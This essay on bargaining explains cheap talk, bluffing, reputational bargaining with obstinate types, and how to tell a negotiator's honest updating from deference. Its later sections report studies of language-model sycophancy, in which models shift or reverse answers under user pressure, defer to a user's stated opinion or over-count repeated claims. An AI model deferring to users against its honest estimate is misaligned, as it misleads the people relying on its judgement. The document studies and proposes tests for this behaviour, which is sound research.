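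Words that cost nothing can also be informative when they concern what a party wants rather than how much it will pay. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a car dealer with one car, either red or blue, that costs the dealer 30. Half the buyers are enthusiasts, who value the car at 48 in their favourite colour and 46 in the other. The rest are sticklers, who will pay 40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges 46 and sells only to enthusiasts, for an average profit of 8.

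Now suppose buyers name their favourite colour before they learn the colour of the car. If the two match, the dealer charges 40 and sells to everyone. If they don't, the dealer charges 46 and sells only to enthusiasts. The dealer's average profit rises to 9, and the buyers' average gain rises from 0.50 to 2. Nobody can do better by lying about the colour, because a buyer who doesn't know which car the dealer has can't tell which answer will lower the price. But an enthusiast wouldn't lose by lying either, so buyers have only a weak incentive to be honest. The example still suggests that a negotiator has more reason to believe "I care more about delivery than about colour" than "this is my top price".

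### When bluffing costs a little

A small cost of lying can restore some information even if the sale is never at risk. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue this for their conflict model, in which a reassuring message costs slightly less for senders who have had a reassuring experience. In their equilibrium, the receiver sometimes cooperates with a sender who is about to choose conflict. That doesn't look like a best reply, but the idea still works in the camera market.

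Suppose that bluffing makes a low-cost seller as uncomfortable as losing 1 would, and that an honest claim causes no discomfort. If buyers never paid 85, no low-cost seller would bluff, and the claim would be believable. If buyers always paid 85, every low-cost seller would bluff, since the gain of 25 outweighs a discomfort of 1. There is an equilibrium in between, where low-cost sellers bluff 26% of the time and buyers pay 85 after 4% of claims. That rate of bluffing leaves the buyer indifferent between the two replies, and the average gain from a bluff is 25 × 0.04 = 1, equal to the discomfort.

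The claim now raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the seller's cost is high from 0.30 to 0.625. Without the discomfort, it could have left that estimate at 0.30. Yet hardly anyone benefits, because the buyer still gains 28 on average and a high-cost seller makes a sale only 4% of the time. If the discomfort of bluffing were equivalent to losing 10, the buyer would pay after 40% of claims. If it were equivalent to losing more than 25, nobody would bluff and the buyer could believe every claim. A tiny discomfort is therefore enough to make claims informative, but recovering most of the lost sales takes a much larger one.

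### Round prices on eBay

Sellers do sometimes admit that they are keen to sell. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that many eBay sellers do so by choosing a round asking price. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12% lower than items at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. The asking price matters to both sides, but making it round costs the seller almost nothing, because a seller who wants $200 can just as easily ask for $198.

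Backus and colleagues give "forty-two dollars and not a penny less" as an example of a claim that buyers should ignore, since a seller who would take less has reason to make it too. They argue that a signal of strength can work only if some sellers have a reason to signal weakness. They studied 10.5 million listings of collectibles, priced between $50 and $550, on which buyers could make an offer instead of paying the asking price. To isolate the effect of roundness, they assumed that outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with price, and measured how far outcomes at exactly $100, $200 and so on differed from those at nearby prices.

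They looked for three things that should all be present if round prices are a real signal.

- **Sorting.** Different kinds of seller should choose different prices. Given the same offer as a share of the asking price, sellers with round prices were more likely to accept it, and they asked for less when they made a counteroffer.
- **Beliefs.** Buyers should know about the sorting. They opened round-priced listings more often, even though these did not appear more often in search results. At $100, $200 and $300, those who bought were also less likely to pay the full asking price without bargaining. The data showed no clear difference at $400 and $500.
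- **Incentives.** Sellers who signal weakness should get something in return. Their first offers came 6 to 11 days sooner, against an average wait of 28 days, and their items sold 10 to 14 days sooner, against an average of 39.

To test whether round-priced goods are simply worse in ways that buyers can see and researchers can't, Backus and colleagues used British listings that American buyers could also see. eBay's search page showed Americans the prices in dollars, so a price that was round in pounds almost never looked round to them. When the price was round in pounds, British buyers' offers fell more than American ones, by about £2 at £100 and between £15 and £19 at £500. Differences in quality can't easily explain this, because both groups saw the same goods. The effect was smaller than in the main comparison. Some of the original gap may have come from the goods, or the British test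 may understate the effect, since Americans saw the price in pounds once they opened the listing.

The evidence on incentives is less complete. The signal needs a trade-off between price and speed to work, but finding one doesn't prove that each kind of seller is choosing correctly. Backus and colleagues tried to calculate how impatient a seller would have to be to find round and precise prices equally good. The answers ranged from hugely negative to hugely positive, depending on what they assumed about sellers' costs and alternatives. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the use of round prices, though. The most experienced sellers also used them often, and their round prices predicted an even larger discount.

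An asking price of $198 is therefore some evidence to a buyer that the seller is firm, because sellers in a hurry tend to ask a round $200. Adding "not a penny less" to the listing would not provide the same evidence unless it also drove some buyers away.

Ordinary messages may help too. In May 2016, eBay's German site began to let desktop users, but not phone users, send a message with an offer. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this reduced the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among those who used the option. People started writing messages immediately, but the benefit came later, and the texts suggest that regular users had to learn what to write.

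### How honest people are when lying is free

In laboratory experiments, people tell the truth more often than the theory predicts. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) studied buyers and sellers with private valuations. In this setting, every equilibrium misses some worthwhile trades. Pairs who could talk before bargaining missed fewer of these trades than any equilibrium allows, especially if they talked face to face. They did this by agreeing on a single price that reflected both valuations, which would be hard if both sides lied freely. Farrell and Rabin, commenting on an earlier version of these experiments, concluded that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

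Listeners also give unverifiable statements more weight than equilibrium reasoning would justify, according to a review of the field by McGinn and Nöth (2012), *Communicating Frames in Negotiations*. In *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) found that lies about private information, and threats that nobody had a reason to carry out, changed both offers and responses. These effects appeared immediately and in later rounds, even though participants had a chance to discover lies and punish them.

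A companion experiment shows when people are most likely to lie. In Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, pairs of strangers played four rounds in which a proposer offered a responder a share of a sum between $13 and $47. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got an outside option of $1 to $5. In some pairs the proposer didn't know the size of the outside option, or the responder didn't know the size of the sum, and both could send written messages. After two rounds, some pairs learned what the other side had been hiding.

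Proposers and responders were about equally likely to choose a deceptive strategy, but proposers told more outright lies. Both were more deceptive when the truth would never come out, and proposers deceived most when they had the most to gain. Responders who discovered a lie then rejected more of that proposer's offers, but this had little effect on how the proposer behaved afterwards.

These results should change a buyer's estimate of how often people bluff. In pure theory, every low-cost seller bluffs whenever buyers respond to the claim. Suppose instead that 40% of low-cost sellers never lie and the rest always bluff. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 and raises the probability of high cost from 0.30 to 0.42. The buyer who values the camera at 100 should pay 85 only if at least about 74% of low-cost sellers are honest.

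A buyer who values the camera at 125 should respond differently. This buyer gains 40 by paying 85, or 65 if the seller accepts a final offer of 60, so paying 85 is better when the chance of refusal is above about 0.38. The buyer should hold out before the seller speaks, but pay after hearing "I can't go lower" from someone in this partly honest population.

The 40% figure is only an illustration, and the experiments don't provide a universal number to replace it. They do indicate that a buyer should assume more honesty if the two sides are talking face to face or the truth is likely to come out later, and less if the seller stands to gain a lot from an undetectable lie. Rates measured on people may be wrong for software, so a buyer facing a language model would need to know how often that model bluffs.

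## Why firmness can pay even when it says nothing about value

Suppose the camera's buyer and seller both know that the seller's cost is 40 and that the buyer values the camera at 100, and neither can trade with anyone else. The seller's refusal to move is then no longer evidence about cost. The buyer may still do well to pay a seller who insists on 76, because the seller could be an obstinate type.

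*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds a theory of bargaining on this possibility. Its obstinate types always demand the same share, accept that share or more, and refuse anything less. They might do this out of habit, pride or a fixed idea of what is fair. Everyone else is flexible but can pretend to be obstinate.

### When only the seller might be obstinate

Abreu and Gul started from a result in Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook. Suppose the seller has a 5% chance of being obstinate and insisting on 76, and everyone knows the buyer is flexible. The seller then gets almost exactly 76, even if the chance of obstinacy is tiny and the seller is less patient than the buyer. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain why in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the field.

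The buyer will turn down 76 only if the seller is fairly likely to soften soon. Each time the seller doesn't soften, the buyer has to raise the probability that the seller is obstinate. The buyer therefore can't keep refusing forever, and there is a latest date by which the buyer pays. Close to that date, a flexible seller would rather hold out than soften, because the buyer is about to pay 76. The buyer therefore gains nothing by waiting through this final period and should pay before it begins. The same reasoning then applies to the new latest date. If offers can follow each other quickly, the buyer pays almost immediately.

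The buyer pays 76 almost immediately, even though the seller is 95% likely to be able to accept less. Nothing the seller did changed the buyer's beliefs, since flexible and obstinate sellers behave identically. The buyer pays because getting a flexible seller to give in is not worth the wait.

### The war of attrition

In Abreu and Gul's model, either side may be obstinate. The camera sale creates a surplus of 60, the difference between 100 and 40. A seller who insists on a price of 76 demands 36, or 0.6 of the surplus, and so does a buyer who insists on 64. Whoever gives in gets the other 24, or 0.4.

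Flexible parties open with these demands too. A flexible buyer who proposed a compromise of 70 would reveal that they can bend, while the seller might still be obstinate. Myerson's result would then apply, and the buyer would soon pay 76. Offering a compromise is therefore about as bad as surrendering, so each side only has to decide when to surrender. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which both sides lose something for as long as it lasts and the first to quit gets the smaller prize. Abreu and Gul prove that bargaining takes this form regardless of the order of offers, as long as both sides can make offers frequently.

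How fast each side gives in depends on the following quantities.

- α_i is the share of the surplus that side i demands. The two demands add up to more than 1.
- r_i is the rate at which side i discounts the future.
- λ_i is side i's concession rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that i gives in, if i has not done so already.

In equilibrium, a flexible side j must find waiting a moment longer exactly as good as giving in now. Waiting costs j the interest on the share 1 − α_i that i's demand leaves. It also brings a chance λ_i that i gives in first, which would raise j's share from 1 − α_i to α_j. Setting the cost equal to the expected benefit gives

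r_j(1 − α_i) = λ_i × [α_j − (1 − α_i)],

λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i) / (α_1 + α_2 − 1).

Suppose both sides discount at 0.1 a day. To keep the buyer waiting, the seller must give in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2 a day. In money, the buyer loses 2.4 a day by waiting (10% of 24) and gains 12 if the seller gives in, which gives the same rate, 2.4 ÷ 12 = 0.2 a day.

Only flexible parties ever give in, so holding out is evidence of obstinacy. If side i starts with probability z_i of being obstinate and doesn't give in immediately, that probability grows to z_i × e^(λ_i t) after t days. The table shows what happens if each side starts with a 5% chance of being obstinate.

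| Day | Probability that a side still holding out is obstinate | Chance that the talks last this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.25% |

An obstinate seller is about eleven times as likely as a flexible one to hold out for ten days. Holding out that long is therefore strong evidence about how the seller will behave, but it is equally likely whatever the camera cost (a likelihood ratio of 1).

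A flexible buyer finds conceding no more attractive on day 10 than on day 1, although the probability that the seller is obstinate has risen from 5% to 37%. Fewer of the remaining sellers are flexible by then, but the flexible ones concede faster, at a rate of 0.32 a day instead of 0.21, so the overall rate of concession stays at 0.2 a day. By about day 15 all the flexible sellers have conceded, and a flexible buyer has no reason to wait any longer.

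On average, a flexible party can do no better than the 24 it would get by giving in at once, whereas an equal split would give each side 30. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, because the talks fail for good only if both sides are obstinate, which happens in one in 400 negotiations. Firmness helps here only in the sense that a party who abandons it unilaterally gives the other side 36.

### Who gives in immediately

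When the two sides differ, one may give in at the very start. Left alone, side i's reputation would reach certainty at

T_i = −ln(z_i) / λ_i.

Both reputations have to reach certainty on the same day. If the seller's got there first, every flexible buyer would give in on that day, and a flexible seller would stop conceding shortly beforehand to wait for it. The side with the larger T_i must therefore give in immediately with some probability, so that those who don't start with a stronger reputation. In his lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives this probability as

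1 − z_i × z_j^(−λ_i/λ_j).

Here are three changes to the seller in the camera example, with expected gains for flexible parties.

| Seller | Who may give in immediately | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the buyer | nobody | 24 | 24 |
| Obstinate with probability 0.10 | buyer, 50% of the time | 24 | 30 |
| Discounts at 0.2 a day | seller, 78% of the time | 33.3 | 24 |
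| Demands 0.7 (a price of 82) | seller, 53% of the time | 27.5 | 24 |

A flexible seller gains 6 when the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller is obstinate rises from 5% to 10%, even though the seller behaves no differently. An impatient seller does badly because the buyer must concede faster to keep the seller waiting, so a buyer who still holds out soon convinces the seller that the buyer is obstinate.

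The greedy seller's price of 82 leaves the buyer only 18, so the buyer loses less by waiting and gains more by winning. The buyer will wait even if the seller rarely gives in. Flexible sellers therefore hold out for longer, which makes holding out weaker evidence that a seller is obstinate. The seller needs about 30 days to build a full reputation for obstinacy, compared with about 22 for the buyer.

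Such differences matter more when obstinacy is rarer. If each side had a one in ten thousand chance of being obstinate, the seller who demanded 82 would give in immediately 90% of the time. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate types can hold many different demands, then as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, delay disappears and side i's share of the surplus approaches r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r_i and r_j are the two sides' discount rates. Two equally patient parties would trade at 70. A seller who discounted twice as fast as the buyer would get a third of the surplus, for a price of 60.

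These sharp predictions depend on obstinate types having no choice about what they demand. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets them choose their opening demand, like a politician who picks her "red lines" knowing that she can't retreat from them later. If obstinate types are rare, the model rules out almost nothing, because any feasible payoff can arise in some equilibrium. If they are common, the parties either agree immediately or face long delays.

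Firmness can also hurt someone who relies on the same reputation in several negotiations. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, study a party who bargains with two opponents at once, as a company might with two unions. Giving in to one union shows the other that the company is willing to compromise. The company never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and it does worse if its reputation for obstinacy lies between those of the two unions. In that case, the union with the weaker reputation benefits.

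### Outside options, exits and deadlines

Now suppose the buyer and the seller each have an outside option worth 27. A buyer convinced that the seller would never take less than 76 would leave, because leaving is worth 27 and buying at 76 is worth 24. A flexible seller therefore gains nothing by seeming obstinate. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, prove that when leaving beats accepting the inflexible demand, flexible parties reveal themselves as soon as they can. In the camera example, they would trade at about 70 straight away. If the outside options were worth 23 instead, giving in would be better than leaving, and the war of attrition would return.

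A modest outside option thus protects the buyer without being used, as long as the seller knows about it. It protects less well against moderate demands. An obstinate seller who insisted on 72 would leave the buyer 28, which is more than 27, so a flexible seller could still profit from imitating that demand. Fanning and Wolitzky therefore think that Compte and Jehiel's objection to the original theory is strongest when there are only a few obstinate types and their demands are fairly aggressive.

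Someone who says "take it or leave it" makes two threats, to stop conceding and to walk out. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, models a negotiation in which one side can set a deadline this way and flexible negotiators can imitate people who would carry out both threats. The result is a single, efficient deal, and bargaining power shifts towards the side that controls the deadline.

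Being able to threaten court action can hurt a claimant as well as help. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, assume that some parties have a justified claim, which a court would recognise, and that these parties issue an ultimatum whenever they get the chance. The others can bluff. A claimant who could have threatened to sue but hasn't starts to look like someone with a weak case. The opportunity to threaten can therefore leave an unjustified claimant worse off, and it never helps when justified claims are extremely rare. In this model, unlike Abreu and Gul's, firmness is informative about whether a claim is justified, because a justified claimant fares better in court.

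A deadline affects when people concede. In Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), flexible parties imitate obstinate ones without knowing exactly when the deadline will fall. They concede at a higher rate when delay costs more, and that cost rises sharply once the deadline could arrive at any moment. Some parties settle immediately, few in the middle, and many near the end. So a buyer who refuses for a week and pays in the last hour need not have learned anything new about the seller's costs.

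Negotiators may be unsure about both values and obstinacy. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) models both kinds of uncertainty. Either party may be committed to a fixed price, and a flexible buyer has a private valuation and a private outside option. When commitment is vanishingly rare and there are many possible valuations and fixed prices, the seller asks for less than the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest valuation. If the lowest outside option were 30 and the lowest valuation were 100, the price would be below 50. The buyer then accepts or leaves immediately, so uncertainty about obstinacy no longer causes delay.

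### Planting obstinate opponents in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, turned Abreu and Gul's model into an experiment. Two participants simultaneously named the share they wanted. If the demands were incompatible, a clock started, and either person could end the contest by accepting the other's demand. Neither could change their demand or suggest a compromise. In some treatments the opponent might be a computer that insisted on a fixed share, and participants didn't know whether they were facing one. In a control treatment, they always faced another person.

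People made the computer's demand more often when their counterpart might be a computer than in the control, so they seem to have understood the advantage of being mistaken for one. Some also opened by asking only for what the computer's demand would leave them, which avoided conflict.

But participants did not follow the theory closely. With one obstinate type on each side, the theory predicts that every flexible person will copy that type's demand, yet many participants asked for an equal split. Overall, they also made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the model predicts. One possible explanation is that some participants were themselves obstinate, which would make the chance of meeting an obstinate opponent higher than the chance of meeting a computer.

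Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, measured imitation in a less restricted game. Students in Oslo and Copenhagen took turns making offers and could change their demands, while the sum they were dividing shrank by 10% each round. In the treatments with robots, a quarter of each participant's opponents were robots that demanded 70%. Half of the main treatments also let either side walk away, in which case each side received a third of the current sum. That is slightly more than the 30% a robot would leave them, so Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts that nobody will imitate the robots when walking away is possible.

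| | Opening demands of exactly 70% | Average delay between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, no outside option | 45% | 1.6 rounds |
| Robots, outside option | 13% | 0.3 rounds |

Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13% of participants were obstinate by nature, because they demanded more than two thirds even when this was likely to drive the other person away. Taking them out leaves about a third of participants imitating the robots when there was no outside option.

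Less imitation and less delay should have saved money, but the total loss hardly changed because people walked out too often. The average demand that made someone leave immediately was 65%, which would have left them 35%, more than the 33% they got by leaving. Dislike of an unequal deal can explain this better than any belief about the opponent, since accepting paid more no matter who made the offer.

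In the treatments without robots, the outside option had no visible effect on imitation. About one opening demand in ten was above two thirds with or without it. Heggedal and colleagues suspect that people imitate obstinacy only if they share an idea of what an obstinate opponent would ask for, and that announcing the robots gave them one, but they didn't measure beliefs directly. In a further treatment, participants found out after each game whether they had faced a person or a robot. They imitated the robots just as often, so embarrassment about pretending doesn't seem to have held them back.

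### Which belief justified the concession

A buyer can therefore have a good reason to pay a firm seller without believing the seller's claim. Someone who hears "I can't go lower" may pay because they think the seller's cost must be high, or because they think the seller will never budge.

The difference affects how an evaluator should judge the buyer. In the original camera market, the seller's cost is private and the buyer either pays 85 or makes a final offer of 60. Suppose 30% of sellers have a cost of 80, 10% are obstinate sellers with a cost of 40 who refuse anything below 85, and the remaining 60% are flexible low-cost sellers who, as before, refuse each early offer of 60 half the time.

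| Refusals so far | Cost is 80 | Low cost, obstinate | Low cost, flexible | Buyer's gain from a final offer of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 10.9 |

A buyer who has to choose after two refusals should pay 85, which is worth 15 to the buyer, because 73% of sellers who have refused twice would also refuse a final offer. Some of them would refuse for reasons unrelated to cost. The probability of a high cost is only 0.55, below the 0.625 that would justify paying if every low-cost seller were flexible, so an evaluator who looked only at the buyer's estimate of the cost would wrongly call the payment an excess concession.

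Watching the negotiation for longer may not reveal which belief the buyer held. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Deepal Basak in which some parties have a high private reservation value and the others imitate them before eventually giving in. Nobody in the model is irrationally obstinate, yet its only equilibrium is the same war of attrition as in Abreu and Gul's model. Real limits and stubbornness can therefore produce identical sequences of refusals and concessions.

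A test of a negotiator's judgement should therefore ask separately about the counterpart's limit and the chance that they will ever move. It should also fix the share of obstinate counterparts in advance and give the negotiator some way of knowing it. Otherwise an evaluator could excuse almost any concession by assuming enough obstinacy. In this market, if low-cost obstinate sellers made up 32.5% of all sellers instead of 10%, the buyer would be right to pay 85 before the seller said anything.

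## How updating and deference can be told apart

Suppose an evaluator has fixed the share of each kind of seller and told the buyer what it is. The buyer's payoffs, prior beliefs and evidence E then determine the warranted concession, C*(E), which is the price an ideal Bayesian negotiator would offer in the buyer's place. (Over many rounds, computing it takes a full model of the bargain.) Anything above that price is excess:

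excess concession = price the buyer offers − C*(E).

In the camera market where half of low-cost sellers falsely say "I can't go lower" and no seller is obstinate, a buyer who hears this should put the probability of high cost at 0.46. A final offer of 60 then has an expected value of 21.5, while paying 85 is worth 15, so C*(E) is 60. A buyer who pays 85 concedes 25 too much, at an expected loss of 6.5, even if the seller's cost turns out to be 80.

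### Three ways to concede too much

A credulous buyer wrongly puts the probability of high cost at 0.70, and paying would be sensible if that were right. A deferential buyer correctly puts it at 0.46 but pays anyway because the seller sounds angry. A buyer who plans poorly also puts it at 0.46 and doesn't mind the anger, but miscalculates. They might multiply the 25 they hope to save by the 54% chance of success, get 13.5, and conclude that a certain 15 is better. They should have compared 15 with 54% of 40, which is 21.6.

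All three pay 85. To tell them apart, an evaluator can tell some buyers that 46% of sellers who make this claim have high costs, and vary the seller's tone.

| Buyer | Knows the 46% figure, calm seller | Knows the 46% figure, angry seller | Has to judge the claim, calm seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | holds | holds | pays |
| Deferential | holds | pays | holds |
| Poor planner | pays | pays | pays |

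Researchers who study sycophancy don't agree on which of these errors it is. Shapira and colleagues attribute it to giving the user's assertion too much weight, which is credulity. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, assume that the model holds an honest belief but reports something else, which is deference. They trained a model by rewarding answers that were more common among its own responses than it had predicted. Under pressure from a user, the trained model reversed 4% of its answers, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. This result fits their assumption but doesn't establish it, because the training could also have made the model less credulous.

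### Five tests

First, an updating buyer responds more strongly when the likelihood ratio is higher. A buyer who pays as often when 10% of low-cost sellers bluff as when all of them do is not responding to the evidence.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, built a version of this test for factual questions. A model favours an answer with probability p, and a source that is right with probability r then asserts the opposite. The odds on the model's original answer become

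p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r,

which is below 1 exactly when r is greater than p. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore change the mind of a model that is 70% sure, but not of one that is 80% sure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made the right choice 64% of the time. After training on examples that stated each source's reliability, it did so 84% of the time, though it still demanded somewhat more reliability than it should have.

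Yang and Yeung also tried training that ignored reliability, and varied how strongly it rewarded the model for updating. At one extreme, the model never accepted a reliable source's correction and rejected a worthless source 85% of the time. At the other, it accepted 97% of the reliable corrections and never rejected the worthless source. Measuring only resistance would have made the first version look good. Shapira and colleagues report the same trade-off in larger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs cases where the buyer should give way as well as cases where they shouldn't.

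Second, an updating buyer doesn't respond to tone when credibility is fixed. Suppose the buyer knows that a coin toss decided whether the seller wrote "I'm afraid I can't go lower" or "I can't go lower, so stop wasting my time". The buyer should be equally likely to pay after either message.

Wording affects how readily language models accept a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on 3,462 false facts, each expressed in 19 ways. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language and the tone people use with small children were among the most persuasive, while statements with "might" and reports of someone else's belief were among the least. A model has good reason to discount "might", because the speaker is claiming less, but no comparable reason to be persuaded by baby talk. An evaluator who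 varies tone should therefore check that the degree of certainty and the stated source haven't changed too.

Third, an updating buyer doesn't count a repeated claim as new evidence. Suppose low-cost sellers who have bluffed once repeat the bluff 95% of the time, and high-cost sellers always repeat the claim. The first claim raises the buyer's probability that the seller has high costs from 0.30 to 0.46, and the second raises it only to 0.47. A buyer who gives three identical claims full weight reaches 0.77 and pays.

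In Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, language models answered a yes-or-no question using three reports from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. When a source's three reports were always identical, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them like 2.9 independent reports. Starting from even odds, one source's message would then produce a belief of about 86%, when 65% would be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct answers almost exactly.

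Telling a model to count each source only once does not always help. Shao and colleagues found that when the three reports were independent, this instruction made Opus 5.5 and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Similarly, a seller's second refusal of 60 can be informative even when a second "I can't go lower" isn't, so the evaluator has to specify how the repetition comes about.

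Fourth, if insistence raises an updating buyer's belief in a limit, then silence or softness lowers it. Suppose all high-cost sellers insist and low-cost sellers bluff at the break-even rate of 0.257. Insistence then occurs 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.257 = 48% of the time. The table compares an updating buyer with one who takes insistence seriously but ignores its absence.

| Seller's behaviour | How often | Updating buyer's probability of high cost | One-way believer's probability |
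|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | 48% | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Does not insist | 52% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.456 |

The updating buyer's beliefs average back to the prior of 0.30. Before the seller has said anything, the one-way believer can already expect to become more convinced that the cost is high, which is a sign of error. A buyer who can predict that their belief will average 0.456 should already hold that belief. The drop after silence is usually less extreme than in this example. If 80% of high-cost sellers and 40% of low-cost sellers insist, the buyer's belief should rise to 0.46 after insistence and fall to 0.125 after silence.

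Statisticians call this averaging the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to look for predictable changes in a language model's confidence from the start of its reasoning to the end. The method needs no answer key, so it can be used when nobody knows the seller's true cost.

Passing this fourth test doesn't prove that a buyer has learned anything. Suppose 100 buyers each start at 0.30. Thirty guess that the cost is high and 70 that it is low, and an agreeable adviser tells each of them they are right. If they all take this as proof, their beliefs still average 0.30, but each buyer is now certain for no good reason. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They also had 557 people try to discover a rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Of those with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the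 rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw examples chosen without regard to their guesses. The evaluator should therefore also check accuracy. When a buyer says 62.5%, the cost should be high about 62.5% of the time.

Fifth, an updating buyer's privately reported belief and their concessions change together. The evaluator can copy the conversation, ask the buyer in the copy how likely a high cost is, and keep the answer from the seller. Suppose an angry tone makes the buyer pay 60% of the time instead of 10%. The buyer is deferring if the reported probability stays at 0.46, and credulous if it jumps to 0.70 even though the anger carries no information.

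A related experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggests that models are credulous, at least on factual questions. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, so a wish to please whoever was reading can't explain much of the effect. But a model's private answer can also misrepresent what drives its behaviour, and the result may not carry over to negotiation, where a model can end an argument by paying.

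### How BASIL separates the speaker from the evidence

The most developed method of this kind comes from Atwell and colleagues' *BASIL*. Its main idea is to compare a model's stated beliefs with what Bayes' rule implies given the model's other stated beliefs. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, the model gives its prior probability of X, its probability of X once E is known, and the probability of E both if X is true and if it is false. The Bayesian answer is then

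P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) ÷ [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)].

The question about X comes in three versions. In the abstract version, the prompt includes only the information that E happens. In the third-party version, someone with a common first name believes X because of E. In the user version, that sentence begins with "I believe" instead. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of adding anyone's opinion, and comparing the last two shows the effect of that opinion being the user's.

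The descriptive measure is the change in the log odds of X from one version to another. The normative measure is the change in the root mean square error between the model's answer and P*(X | E). A model that leans towards the user can therefore score badly on the first measure and still have a lower error on the second.

Atwell and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, the model read part of a conversation and forecast how it would end. Some of these conversations were negotiations, including haggling over Craigslist goods, but the model did not take part in them. In the second, it judged whether an action was moral, and in the third, whether behaviour would be socially acceptable, with the country as the evidence. Another language model wrote the evidence for the first two tasks. Two human annotators checked a sample and rated 77% of the conversation evidence and 92% of the moral evidence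 as high quality.

The results below are changes in log odds, from asking each model directly for a probability.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Making it the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 1.16 would take a model from 50% to 76%, and a shift of 0.07 only to 52%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's movement came from hearing any opinion at all. A study that compared only the abstract and user prompts would have counted all of that movement as sycophancy. The first column is harder to interpret than the second because the abstract prompt states E as a fact, while the third-party prompt gives it only as someone's reason. The third-party and user prompts differ only in who is speaking.

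On the normative measure, the effect of the user's opinion depended on the model's starting point. Where a model already overestimated X and the user's opinion pushed it higher, its error rose by 0.03 to 0.21. Raising an estimate that is already too high always increases the error, so only the size of the increase is informative. Where the model had underestimated X, the same push reduced the error by 0.09 to 0.36. Atwell and colleagues don't count this as better reasoning. If the correct estimate is 0.46, a camera buyer who says 0.38 to a calm seller and 0.46 to an angry one is more accurate with the angry seller, but anger is a bad reason to change the estimate.

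These models were also far from consistent before anyone expressed an opinion. In the abstract version, their average error was about 0.31 when they were asked directly and 0.43 when they were asked how many times out of ten they would say that X was true. An evaluator who relies on privately reported beliefs should ask in more than one way.

### What bargaining changes

BASIL's ideal, a model that treats the user's opinion like anyone else's, would be a mistake in bargaining because the seller gains if the buyer believes the seller's claim. Suppose a market observer with nothing at stake says that the seller's cost is high. The observer says this about 80% of high-cost sellers and 20% of low-cost ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the buyer's probability that the cost is high should rise to 0.63. The seller's own claim, with a bluff rate of one half, has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should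 raise that probability only to 0.46. The correct difference between the two shifts in log-odds is ln 2 − ln 4 = −0.69, so a buyer who shifts equally for both believes the seller too much.

The evaluator must also treat the claim itself as evidence. In BASIL the evidence is the reason E, and the Bayesian answer ignores the fact that somebody has asserted X. In the camera market, the seller's assertion may be the only evidence. The evaluator must therefore ask the buyer how likely each kind of seller is to say "I can't go lower", and use those two probabilities in Bayes' rule.

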